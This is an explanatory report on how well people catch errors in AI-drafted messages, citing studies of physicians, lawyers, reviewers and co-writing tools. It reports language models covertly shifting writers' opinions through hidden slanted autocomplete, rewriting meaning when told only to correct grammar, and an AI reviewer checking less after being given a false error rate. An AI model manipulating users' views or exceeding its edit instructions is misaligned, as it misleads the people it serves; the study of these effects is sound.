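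The formula also omits delay. A correct answer that waits two days for approval counts as harmless, even if the patient needed it that evening. A discarded draft counts as a complete success, although the person who asked may get no reply. Wu and colleagues found that doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37 per cent of cases, compared with 2.9 to 24.6 per cent for the AI systems they tested. Their cases were questions on which a doctor had sought specialist advice, so silence would usually matter less in ordinary correspondence.

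Extra messages can also do good. In the example with doubled volume and a 30 per cent detection rate, 98 harmful messages go out, nearly five times as many as with unaided writing. If the reviewer corrects and sends the drafts she catches, 1,902 sound messages also go out, compared with 980 with unaided writing. The tool therefore adds 922 sound messages and 78 harmful ones, which is a net benefit only if one harmful message outweighs fewer than about 12 sound ones.

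## How often reviewers catch errors in machine drafts

The 30 per cent detection rate in those examples was illustrative, but doctors did about that well in a real test. In a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*, Joshua Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to patients, some of them faulty, and looked at what they corrected. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts.

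### Twenty doctors and four faulty drafts

The physicians worked at 13 sites of a hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area. In a simulation, each of them reviewed 18 drafts and could edit them before "sending" them. Four drafts contained errors, which Biro and Ratwani describe in *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*:

- One misspelt the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination.
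- One misstated how urgent a possible blood clot was.
- One gave general advice about stomach viruses when a child had clear signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that needs urgent treatment.

Between 13 and 15 physicians failed to deal properly with each error, according to a summary by epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. Only five recognised the ketoacidosis, and only one corrected all four drafts.

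Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* adds that 35 to 45 per cent of the physicians sent the faulty drafts without any edits. That is seven to nine of the 20, so for each faulty draft another four to eight changed something but left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as evidence of careful review would have wrongly concluded that these physicians had reviewed the draft carefully.

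PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that, in a survey after the test, 95 per cent of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90 per cent trustworthy and 75 per cent safe to use. All but one physician had sent at least one faulty reply during the test, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe.

The detection rates are rough because only 20 physicians took part. The rate for the ketoacidosis draft was five out of 20, or 25 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent. Four errors also can't represent all the mistakes a model might make.

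It's hard to tell whether the simulation overstated or understated how often physicians catch errors in practice. No real patient could come to harm, so they may have taken less care than usual. But 22 per cent of the drafts were faulty, probably far more than a hospital would tolerate, and frequent errors should keep reviewers alert. The physicians also wrote no replies of their own for comparison, and some might have overlooked the ketoacidosis even without a misleading draft. Still, a detection rate of a third is less than half the 71 per cent that the reviewer in the earlier example needed to match her unaided writing.

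### Edited replies that still follow the draft

Chen and colleagues ran an earlier experiment in Boston in 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that newer models have long overtaken. Six cancer doctors each answered 26 invented patient messages, first by writing their own replies and then by editing GPT-4's drafts. They considered 58 per cent of the drafts acceptable without editing, according to Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study.

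The doctors rated the drafts 156 times. In 11 of these ratings (7.1 per cent) they saw a risk of severe harm if the draft went out unedited, and in one they saw a risk of death. In most of the harmful drafts, the model had misjudged or misstated how urgent the patient's problem was. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can do well in medical exams and still make this kind of mistake, because the exams mainly test knowledge.

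Doctors changed the drafts little when they edited them. The drafts averaged 169 words before editing and 160 after, while the doctors' own replies averaged 34. Chen and colleagues also sorted the content of every reply into ten categories, such as telling the patient to come in urgently or explaining how to manage symptoms at home. The edited replies had much the same mix of content as the drafts and a very different mix from the doctors' own replies. The drafts were less likely than the doctors' own replies to tell patients to come in and more likely to offer general education and self-care advice.

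The doctors' replies also became more alike. Their agreement about content, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.10 when they wrote unaided to 0.52 when they edited the model's drafts. Chen and colleagues suspect the doctors adopted the model's assessment of the case when they should have used the draft only to express their own.

Time pressure, rather than the draft's influence, may explain some of this. A busy doctor who types 34 words leaves out a lot of useful advice, and might gladly keep it when it is already written. But that doesn't explain why doctors who would have told a patient to come in sent drafts that didn't say so. One of the eye doctors in the study by Sharma and colleagues reported feeling the influence: "These answers can manipulate our thinking."

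The danger ratings describe the drafts before editing, so Chen and colleagues' results don't give a detection rate. But the results do suggest that a doctor who has read a draft may no longer judge the case independently, which is one reason the rate might be low.

### The pull of a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. It can make people follow wrong advice, or overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. A related effect, anchoring, draws people's judgement towards the first figure or answer they see.

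Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured how AI estimates helped and misled 28 pathology experts. The experts looked at 20 tissue images and estimated what percentage of the cells were tumour cells. Two weeks later they repeated the task with an AI's estimate on the screen. Their accuracy improved overall, but about 7 per cent of the time an expert who had been right the first time switched to a wrong answer after seeing a wrong estimate from the AI. Earlier studies in other medical fields found rates of 6 to 11 per cent.

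When researchers know what a person thought before seeing the advice, they can calculate how far the advice moved them:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and the expert settles on 50, the expert has given the AI's advice a weight of 10 ÷ 20 = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means they adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people typically gave advice a weight of about 0.3, and a study in which family doctors assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a weight of 0.54. In their own experiment, which they analysed with a related statistical model, the AI's estimate had almost as much influence on the final estimate as the expert's first estimate did.

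A weight of 0.5 is reasonable if the adviser is as good as you are, but people give bad advice much of that weight too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

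| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made little difference when the suggestions were right. More experienced radiologists did much better when the suggestions were wrong, but even the most experienced then got more than half of the mammograms wrong. The radiologists were choosing a category for an image, so the percentages don't carry over to reviewing text, but something similar seems to happen with current AI. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which a state-of-the-art language model's wrong answers misled physicians in their diagnoses.

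### Rare errors, polished sentences and too little time

Biro and colleagues suspect that the physicians in their study became less watchful because most of the drafts were fine. People find it hard to keep looking for something that seldom appears. Each check is also less worthwhile when errors are rare, as in the example of the reviewer's bonus.

*Counting the Bandages* (2026) shows this with a reviewer that can't get bored, the AI model Claude Sonnet 5.5. Under its instructions, each lookup took three minutes and each missed error wasted ten hours. Checking every line of a draft took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worth doing if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contained an error (27 ÷ 600 minutes). In one test, 30 per cent of the drafts contained an error, but the prompt gave the figure as 3 per cent. The false figure reduced lookups by about seven per draft.

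In another part of the experiment, the model caught none of the faulty drafts without lookups, 32 per cent with one, 48 per cent with three and all of them with nine. Human reviewers may respond differently, but an operator who has heard that the software is almost always right has the same reason to skip the check.

Fluent wording is another likely reason reviewers miss errors. When GPT-2 wrote something false, the sentence was often clumsy enough to make a reader suspicious, but current models write false sentences as smoothly as true ones. Sarah Preum, a computer scientist who co-led the study of patient messages at Dartmouth, says that "AI can sound like a doctor but not think like one". *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that confident language increases automation bias, but reports finding no studies that tested this directly. A study could do so by putting the same error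 into a polished draft and a clumsy one and comparing how many reviewers notice it.

Studies have found mixed effects of time pressure on how much people rely on machines. Rosbach and colleagues limited the time experts had for half of the images. Under the limit, the experts didn't switch from right to wrong answers any more often, but they relied more on the AI and their wrong answers were further from the truth. In some earlier studies, people also relied more on a machine when they were in a hurry, but in others they relied on it less.

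There is better evidence that people avoid corrections that take effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion if doing so took extra work, or if they already viewed AI favourably. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that people defer more to a machine when its output is hard to verify. An operator can delete an insult in a second, but to correct the invented figure about surgeons she has to find the real one, which gives her a reason to hope the draft is right.

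### Mistakes that leave nothing on the page

The draft about stomach viruses left out the most important possibility, but every statement in it may have been true. A physician who checked each one could still have sent it. To catch the omission, she would have had to work out for herself what the reply should contain, which is the work a draft is supposed to save.

Omissions are also common. Biro and Ratwani describe a second study, of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's notes. The researchers found 127 errors in 44 draft notes of scripted consultations, most often omissions of something the doctor and patient had discussed. Better models don't seem to have solved this. *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?* cites a 2026 evaluation by Grolleau and colleagues in which 100 clinical summaries by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro contained two invented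 statements and 25 omissions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians who commented on AI summaries of patients' records also complained more often about missing information than invented information.

Machines have trouble with omissions too. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review them. The best system found 71 errors, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that no system found were all places where Litvak had deleted information.

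Not every omission is a failure of review. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 drafts, six of which left something out. When six physicians wrote notes on those six cases without AI, 21 of their 36 notes lacked the item missing from the draft. Either the missing items didn't matter much or doctors are just as likely to forget them, and in both cases the drafts were hardly worse than unaided writing.

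When reviewers correct drafts, they often correct details they can see. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians frequently revised names, doses and test details. But reviewers can also miss visible errors. At least 13 of the 20 physicians in Biro and colleagues' study missed a misspelt medicine name.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who sign a court filing are responsible for what it says, much like doctors who approve a reply. A common AI error in filings is citing court decisions that don't exist. This error is unusually easy to check because anyone with access to a legal database can look up the decisions.

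In 2023, a judge in New York penalised two lawyers for submitting a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) reports that courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving material invented by AI. The figure comes from a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris. The database held 712 decisions at the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025), and 2,184 on 10 October 2026, according to the legal software company Vaquill (2026).

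Most of these cases involve people who represented themselves and had no professional training, but many involve lawyers. An analysis by Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, found 114 American cases involving lawyers in Charlotin's database in 2025, when it was much smaller. Specialised software is no guarantee against invented cases, since some entries in the database list products from LexisNexis, a major legal publisher, as the source.

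A second professional doesn't always catch what the first one missed. Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the trial judge as AI users in *Payne v. The State*, decided in Georgia in May 2026. The material included two invented decisions and two misrepresented ones. The state's Supreme Court cancelled the trial court's order and imposed a six-month ban on appearing before it.

A Delaware case shows that a lawyer's signature on a brief can be weak evidence that the lawyer checked it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a judge found three lawyers in breach of professional rules over a brief with invented authorities, but fined only two. The third had received the brief at the last minute and still accepted responsibility for its errors.

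Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) listed 100 suspected and confirmed UK cases of AI hallucinations and fake citations by October 2026. A month later, Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reported that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales that year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented.

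None of these lists gives a detection rate, because they leave out invented citations that lawyers removed before filing and those that no court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings people have written with AI, though the number must be rising. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates used AI at work in 2026, up from 80 per cent a year earlier. Charlotin's list could therefore have tripled even if lawyers had become better at checking.

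The cases show that professional duty and the threat of punishment don't always get lawyers to do even a simple check. Penalties can be heavy, and heise's *AI hallucinations in court* mentions a federal court in Oregon that imposed sanctions of more than $100,000 on one lawyer. Most lawyers presumably know that AI invents cases, so when one files a fake, the most likely explanation is that nobody looked it up.

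In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* also printed unchecked AI text, a summer reading list in which ten of the 15 books did not exist, although most of the authors were real. A freelance writer had compiled it with AI for a syndicated supplement and admitted that he hadn't checked it. The newspaper's own editors hadn't reviewed the supplement before publication. The incident shows that a newspaper's name on a text doesn't prove that anyone checked it, but like the court cases, it can't show how often journalists catch such errors.

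### Do people and AI do better together?

Reviewers do more than catch errors, so it also matters whether a person and a machine do better work overall when combined. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

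The table gives the average effect as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. A positive number means the combination did better. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Person and AI together, compared with | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
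| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creation tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, where that was the person | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People usually did better with AI than alone, although Vaccaro and colleagues found signs that journals favour studies with this result. But on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone.

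In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, people identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI when it is right.

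Reviewing a draft can involve both types of task. Rewriting a reply is creation, in which people write or make something open-ended, while choosing between "send" and "discard" is a decision between fixed options. The difference between the two types was statistically significant, which gives some reason to expect more from a reviewer who works on the text than from one who only approves it. But the gain for creation tasks is based on just 34 results and might be zero. It is also a gain in whatever quality the experimenters measured, which may not be accuracy. A reviewer can make a reply warmer and clearer but leave in its invented figure about surgeons.

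The experiments are now old, and AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks. If the pattern holds, people will increasingly make the combined result worse than the AI's work alone. Vaccaro and colleagues still see one good reason to keep people involved, which is that they might prevent rare but very damaging errors. However, the physicians who sent advice about stomach viruses to a child with ketoacidosis did not prevent such an error.

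### When reviewers do well

Other reviewers have done much better. One of the 50 emergency department drafts described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who worked with the draft removed the passage, and the one who left it in was the least experienced. *For the record* reports a large reduction in errors when people corrected drafts from speech recognition software, which transcribes what somebody has said.

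*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (2026) reports that cardiologists using AMIE, a Google model, recorded invented or unsupported statements in eight of 107 cases, including a finding that appeared in none of the scans' reports. The model often corrected itself when a cardiologist challenged it. The cardiologists could only record the statements they noticed, so the number they missed is unknown.

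In a 2026 randomised trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors had copied from a chatbot that helped prepare consultations. They trained a classifier to tell whether a doctor's notes were written with the chatbot's help, and the classifier did hardly better than chance. This is reassuring, given how noticeable copying was in Chen and colleagues' experiment. However, a doctor who also meets the patient has much more information than one who has only a message and a draft.

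Nobody seems to have repeated Biro and colleagues' test with drafts from the strongest current models. Researchers who try will probably have to insert the errors themselves. One part of *Counting the Bandages* couldn't go ahead as planned because all 120 machine drafts were correct. Clinicians in Cao and colleagues' study much preferred the newer drafts to Epic's, but Cao and colleagues say the study did not establish clinical safety.

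The clearest difference between the successes and the failures is whether the reviewer had something to check the draft against. A doctor correcting a transcript usually knows what she said, and one who reads about a splint can ask whether anybody applied it. The physicians who read about stomach viruses had only the message, so they had to diagnose the child themselves with a plausible answer already in front of them. The operator answering the message about Muslims has a similar problem when the draft cites a figure, unless she has a source at hand.

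Having something to compare the draft with helps only if reviewers use it, as the example of the lawyers and the invented cases shows. They are more likely to use it when checking is quick, they expect to find errors and they have enough time. Experience also helps, judging by the radiologists and the emergency physicians.

Reviewers also differ a great deal. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, a study of 960 AI-drafted notes, one physician changed an average of 1.9 per cent of the words while another changed 69.3 per cent. An edit rate isn't a detection rate, but two physicians with such different habits probably don't catch the same share of errors. An organisation that wants to know its own detection rate will have to test its own reviewers on drafts with known errors.

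## Who writes first: the machine or the person

A reviewer who writes something of her own before seeing a draft can compare the two. A physician who had already typed "could be ketoacidosis, go to hospital" would have noticed at once that the draft about stomach viruses conflicted with her note, though writing first would not have helped a physician who hadn't thought of ketoacidosis.

Most drafting tools write before the person does, which makes a draft's influence hard to detect. Calculating the weight of advice requires the person's own first estimate, and someone who reads the draft first never makes one. Chen and colleagues could tell that GPT-4's drafts had influenced the cancer doctors only because they also had replies that the doctors had written unaided.

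Judging before seeing the AI's answer only partly protects a person from its influence. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment in which people decided whether 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 32.7 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. Everyone judged before seeing the AI's answer, so these figures can't show how much judging first helped.

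### Suggestions that change opinions

Machine suggestions can change what writers believe as well as what they write. For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people in the United States to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest used a GPT-3 assistant that suggested the next words whenever they paused for three-quarters of a second. Hidden instructions slanted its suggestions in favor of social media for one group and against it for another.

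People who wrote with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and people with the critical assistant were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Those with an assistant wrote 63 per cent of their sentences without taking any suggestion, and accepted only 11.5 per cent whole. The effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it was still about half as large among those who took four to six minutes.

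In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shift in average opinion was small for both assistants (0.22 and 0.19 on a scale similar to Hedges' g). Few people noticed the slant, with 10 per cent calling the suggestions unbalanced when they matched the writer's own view and 30 per cent when they contradicted it.

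Jakesch and colleagues deliberately made the slant strong and avoided topics on which people have very fixed views. An experienced operator answering hate speech is probably harder to sway, but she would also see many more suggestions than anyone in the experiment.

Some of the same researchers published a follow-up in March 2026, with two experiments and 2,582 participants, according to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. The issues were more divisive, and Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* mentions the death penalty and voting rights for felons. Attitudes again moved towards the AI's position, and Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that this happened even to people who used none of the suggested text. The researchers tried warning participants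 about the bias before and after the task, but "nothing helped", according to Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies.

A reviewer can therefore discard a draft and still absorb some of its point of view. The edit rate wouldn't reveal this, because none of the draft is left in the final text. An assistant could also use this influence for good, such as by steering an angry bystander away from blaming all Muslims for a crime. These experiments measured opinions but didn't test whether anyone sent a more harmful message as a result.

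### Corrections that change the meaning

Writing first offers little protection if the writer then has a model polish the whole text. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and then revised after reading an expert's comments. The researchers gave the original essays and the comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with instructions that ranged from improving the whole essay to correcting only the grammar.

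The researchers then measured how much the meaning changed between versions, using numerical representations like those in *ParsCN*. When students revised their own essays, the meaning shifted slightly and in various directions. The models' revisions shifted it further and mostly in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only grammar.

These distances also reflect style, so they may exaggerate how much the meaning changed, but individual sentences show that the change can be serious. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. Claude Haiku, asked to correct the grammar, wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reversed the student's reason but kept the conclusion. All three models were small and cheap, and the strongest current models may follow such instructions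 better.

In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o mini as they wished. Heavy use was associated with a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that took neither side. Heavy users were also more likely to say the essay wasn't in their own voice. But they chose how much to use the model, so they may have had weaker opinions to begin with.

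Neutrality can be a serious fault in sensitive text. For example, a reply to the message about Muslims fails at its only task if it politely presents both sides as having merit.

Professional writing shows a similar pattern. An earlier analysis found that AI had written or heavily edited 21 per cent of the expert reviews for a major machine learning conference in 2026. Abdulhai and colleagues found that these reviews gave scores a point higher on average and put less weight on whether the research was clear and significant. Again, AI may not have caused these differences, because lenient or hurried reviewers may be more likely to use it.

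### Who brings the ideas

Fundal, Bizzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Introduce, Models Elaborate*, studied stories that two writers had made up in alternating turns. The writers were two people, two copies of a model, or one of each. To measure how much each turn added, the researchers had another language model estimate the probability of every token. The less probable a token is, the higher its surprisal:

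Surprisal = −log₂(probability)

A token with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of one in eight has 3 bits. Suppose a turn averages 5 bits per token when a model scores it alone, and 3.5 bits when the model scores it with the story so far as context. The story then accounts for 30 per cent of the turn's surprisal, and the rest is new.

When a person and a model wrote a story together, the story so far explained about 30 per cent of the person's turns and 53 per cent of the model's. So the person introduced more new material than the model, which mostly developed what was already there. The researchers also measured how much each turn helped predict the next, which indicates how much the next writer took from it.

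| Who wrote the turn | Who wrote the next one | How much more predictable the next turn became |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Model | 30.0% |
| Model | Person | 12.0% |
| Person | Person | 17.2% |
| Model | Model | 38.4% |

Models built on the previous turn much more than people did, whether a person or a model had written it. People's influence in mixed pairs therefore came largely from the model building on what they wrote.

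These were short stories, mostly by students, but the same habit would matter in sensitive writing. A model will probably expand an operator's opening if it is a good argument, but it may also build a convincing paragraph around a mistake, such as the invented figure about surgeons. When the model writes first, the operator has to supply anything unexpected herself, as one expert did by pointing out that Barack Obama's remark about border checks dated from 2005.

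### Peer supporters who write first

In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested HAILEY, a tool that offers help to peer supporters only after they have started writing a reply. These supporters are mostly untrained and answer people in distress on platforms such as TalkLife. If a supporter accepts the help, HAILEY suggests sentences to add or to replace ones she has written, and she can use, reword or ignore each suggestion.

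In one example, someone writes that their job is getting more stressful every day, and the supporter tells them not to worry. HAILEY suggests replacing this with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding a question about whether the person has talked to their boss.

The researchers randomly assigned 300 TalkLife users to write with or without HAILEY. After brief training in empathy, each person answered ten real posts, but the replies didn't go to the people who wrote the posts. A classifier then scored the empathy in each reply from 0 to 6.

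| Peer supporters | Average score without HAILEY | Average score with HAILEY | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.48 | 1.77 | 19.6% |
| Those who found writing replies hard | 1.25 | 1.74 | 38.9% |
| Those who did not | 1.60 | 1.79 | 11.9% |

With HAILEY, supporters who found the task hard did almost as well as the others. But they reported their difficulties only at the end, when using the tool might already have affected their answers. The percentages also make the gains sound larger than they were, since 19.6 per cent is only 0.29 points on a six-point scale. When other TalkLife users compared replies, they preferred the one written with HAILEY 47 per cent of the time, preferred the one written without it 37 per cent of the time, and otherwise rated the two as equal.

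Few participants depended on the tool. Among those whose habits the researchers could classify, 22 per cent never asked for suggestions, and fewer than 3 per cent asked for them on every post and always used them. About 18 per cent put the tool's ideas into their own words.

The trial measured how much empathy the replies expressed, but not how the people in distress felt or whether any reply did harm. It also left out posts about suicidal thoughts and self-harm, where a bad reply could do the most damage. More empathy doesn't guarantee better advice. For example, the question about talking to the boss could be hurtful if the boss is causing the stress.

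In *Leveraging AI for Democratic Discourse* (2023), Lisa Argyle, Christopher Bail and colleagues tested a similar idea in political arguments. They set up online chats between people who disagreed about gun control, and in some chats gave one person an assistant built on GPT-3. When that person wrote a message, the assistant offered more considerate ways to phrase it. The writer could choose one, edit it or send the original. The assistant improved the tone and reported quality of the conversations and made people more willing to respect their opponents' right to take part in politics, but it didn't change their views on gun control.

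The assistant used by Jakesch and colleagues changed opinions, unlike the one in the gun control experiment. This may be because it supplied the next argument, while the gun control assistant reworded a point the writer had already made. But people also tend to have firmer views on gun control than on the value of social media, so who writes first may not explain the difference. Unlike the HAILEY trial, the gun control experiment included the people who received the messages, but it measured the quality of conversations, which is only indirect evidence about harm.

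### CounterQuill's three stages

Ding, Ping and colleagues (2024), in *CounterQuill*, describe a tool that makes people think about a hateful message before they write a reply to it. It has three stages:

1. Learning. Short lessons and a quiz explain hate speech, including the kind that avoids open insults, and show how an empathetic reply can work.
2. Brainstorming. The user marks the group under attack in yellow and the dehumanising claim in green, then compares the result with a reference answer. She also answers two questions, about the stereotypes in the message and how it might affect the person it targets. The tool comments on her answers, and she saves any useful ideas as notes.
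3. Co-writing. Her own answers appear as a first draft, which she can edit freely. She can also select a sentence and ask the tool to correct its grammar, make it more empathetic or rewrite it using her notes.

Twenty people each wrote one reply with CounterQuill and one with ChatGPT. Both tools used GPT-3.5, and half the people started with each one. Higher numbers in the table mean more of the quality named.

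| | ChatGPT | CounterQuill |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 9.1 minutes | 29.5 minutes, including 10.5 for co-writing |
| Satisfaction with the reply | 4.00 | 6.47 |
| Willingness to post it | 3.53 | 6.29 |
| Effort | 2.53 | 3.82 |
| Frustration | 3.06 | 1.47 |

People worked harder with CounterQuill but were less frustrated and much more willing to post the result. Ding and colleagues conclude that it gave people a stronger sense of ownership over the text. They acknowledge that they didn't measure ownership directly. They inferred it from satisfaction, willingness to post, and interviews in which 14 of the 20 participants described a greater sense of initiative or ownership.

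The comparison can't show that writing first caused the improvement, because CounterQuill also gave people about 20 minutes of teaching and preparation, which ChatGPT did not. The ratings came from the writers themselves, who may have been generous to CounterQuill in front of the people who had built it.

One participant commented, "If I didn't answer those questions, I might have been more offensive." This suggests the questions might prevent some abuse before a machine writes anything. To test that, researchers would need to compare replies by people who had and hadn't answered the questions, and have others judge those replies.

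### Ownership depends on more than the share of text

*Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who wrote less of a text felt less ownership of it. AI suggestions of whole paragraphs could improve the writing but made it feel less like their own. *Co-Writing with AI, on Human Terms* (2025) found that writers feel most ownership over whatever they see as their main contribution, such as the ideas or the individual sentences, and are more willing to delegate the rest.

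In *PeerPen* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 15 people tried both orders while answering posts from online mental health communities. One button wrote a complete reply, and another suggested local changes to text already in the box. In interviews, participants' sense of ownership depended partly on how much text the AI supplied, but also on whether the message came from them and they decided how to express it. By this reasoning, a person's draft can still feel like their own after many small AI corrections, even though a machine draft containing just as many of their words might not.

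Participants also rated their finished replies out of 5 for empathy and safety. Replies made with the button that wrote complete replies averaged 4.59 for empathy and 4.82 for safety, and those made with the button that suggested changes averaged 4.63 and 4.74. The ratings can't show which order is better, because many people generated a draft and then used the other button to improve it, and because participants were judging the safety of their own replies.

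Eight of the 15 people mainly read posts in these communities without answering, and said they felt uncomfortable writing supportive replies. A tool that requires the person to write first is little help to someone who can't begin, and the person in distress might then get no reply. This is a strong argument for letting the machine write first.

Either order could create another problem, which Kim and colleagues call authorship spillover. Participants expected that if AI help became common, readers would start to doubt replies that people had written by themselves. This is a small group's prediction, not an observed effect, but if it is right, even a volunteer who never used the tool could lose some of her readers' trust.

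### Reasoning after the tool is gone

The order may also affect how well people write without help afterwards. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed or kept?*, randomly assigned 900 people to write an essay on a public policy question in one of three ways. One group had to submit a position and an outline before the AI became available, then record at least one disagreement with it and write the final text in their own words. Another group was told to use the AI's text with minimal changes. The third group had no AI.

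Everyone wrote a second essay without AI, 15 to 20 minutes later. Raters who didn't know which group a writer belonged to scored the reasoning from 1 to 7. The main analysis covers the 659 people left after the researchers removed those who hadn't finished, had failed attention checks or seemed to have used AI against the rules.

While the AI was available, people who outlined first scored 0.78 points higher than those who adopted its text, and took about a minute longer. On the second essay, people who had never used the AI outscored those who had adopted its text by 0.38 points, but not those who had outlined first.

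The groups differed in more than who went first. People in the outline group also had to compare, judge and rewrite, so Liu and colleagues attribute the result to the whole way of working. The adopters' instructions were also extreme, and nobody tested whether the effect lasted beyond that session. If something similar happens in sensitive writing, an operator who has spent an hour approving drafts may reason slightly worse when she has to discard one and write the reply herself.

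### Which order lets out fewer harmful messages

When the person writes first, her own mistakes replace the machine's as the main source of harm. The formula for human review can describe this with the roles reversed. As before, V is the number of messages and b is the share of the person's own messages that are harmful. Two other quantities describe the tool:

- s, the share of her harmful messages that the tool's suggestions put right
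- a, the share of her sound messages that become harmful because she accepts a bad suggestion

Harmful messages sent = V × [b(1 − s) + (1 − b)a]

Suppose s is 30 per cent and a is 0.25 per cent. The table compares the resulting number of harmful messages per 1,000 with the numbers from two earlier examples of machine-first writing. In one, 7 per cent of drafts are harmful and the reviewer catches 30 per cent of them. In the other, 1 per cent are harmful and she catches 10 per cent of them. All the figures are invented.

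| Writer | Unaided | Person first | Machine first, 7% of drafts harmful | Machine first, 1% of drafts harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful operator (b = 0.5%) | 5 | 6 | 49 | 9 |
| Ordinary writer (b = 2%) | 20 | 16 | 49 | 9 |
| Angry bystander (b = 50%) | 500 | 351 | 49 | 9 |

The careful operator should write first with either model, and the ordinary writer should do so only with the weaker one. The careful operator does best with no tool at all, because bad suggestions spoil more of her messages than good ones repair. The angry bystander sends far fewer harmful messages when the machine writes first, whichever model he uses. Better models should also make better suggestions, which would improve the results when the person writes first, but how much depends on what the tool checks. HAILEY, for example, suggests ways to express more empathy but does not check for false figures.

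Comparing the two orders would require values for s and a, which nobody has measured for any of these tools. It would also have to account for labour. CounterQuill took more than three times as long as ChatGPT, and Schmidt and Koch's browser tool, which asks for the user's own ideas first, was slower than unaided writing. An NGO with thousands of unanswered messages may not have time for that, even if each reply is safer.

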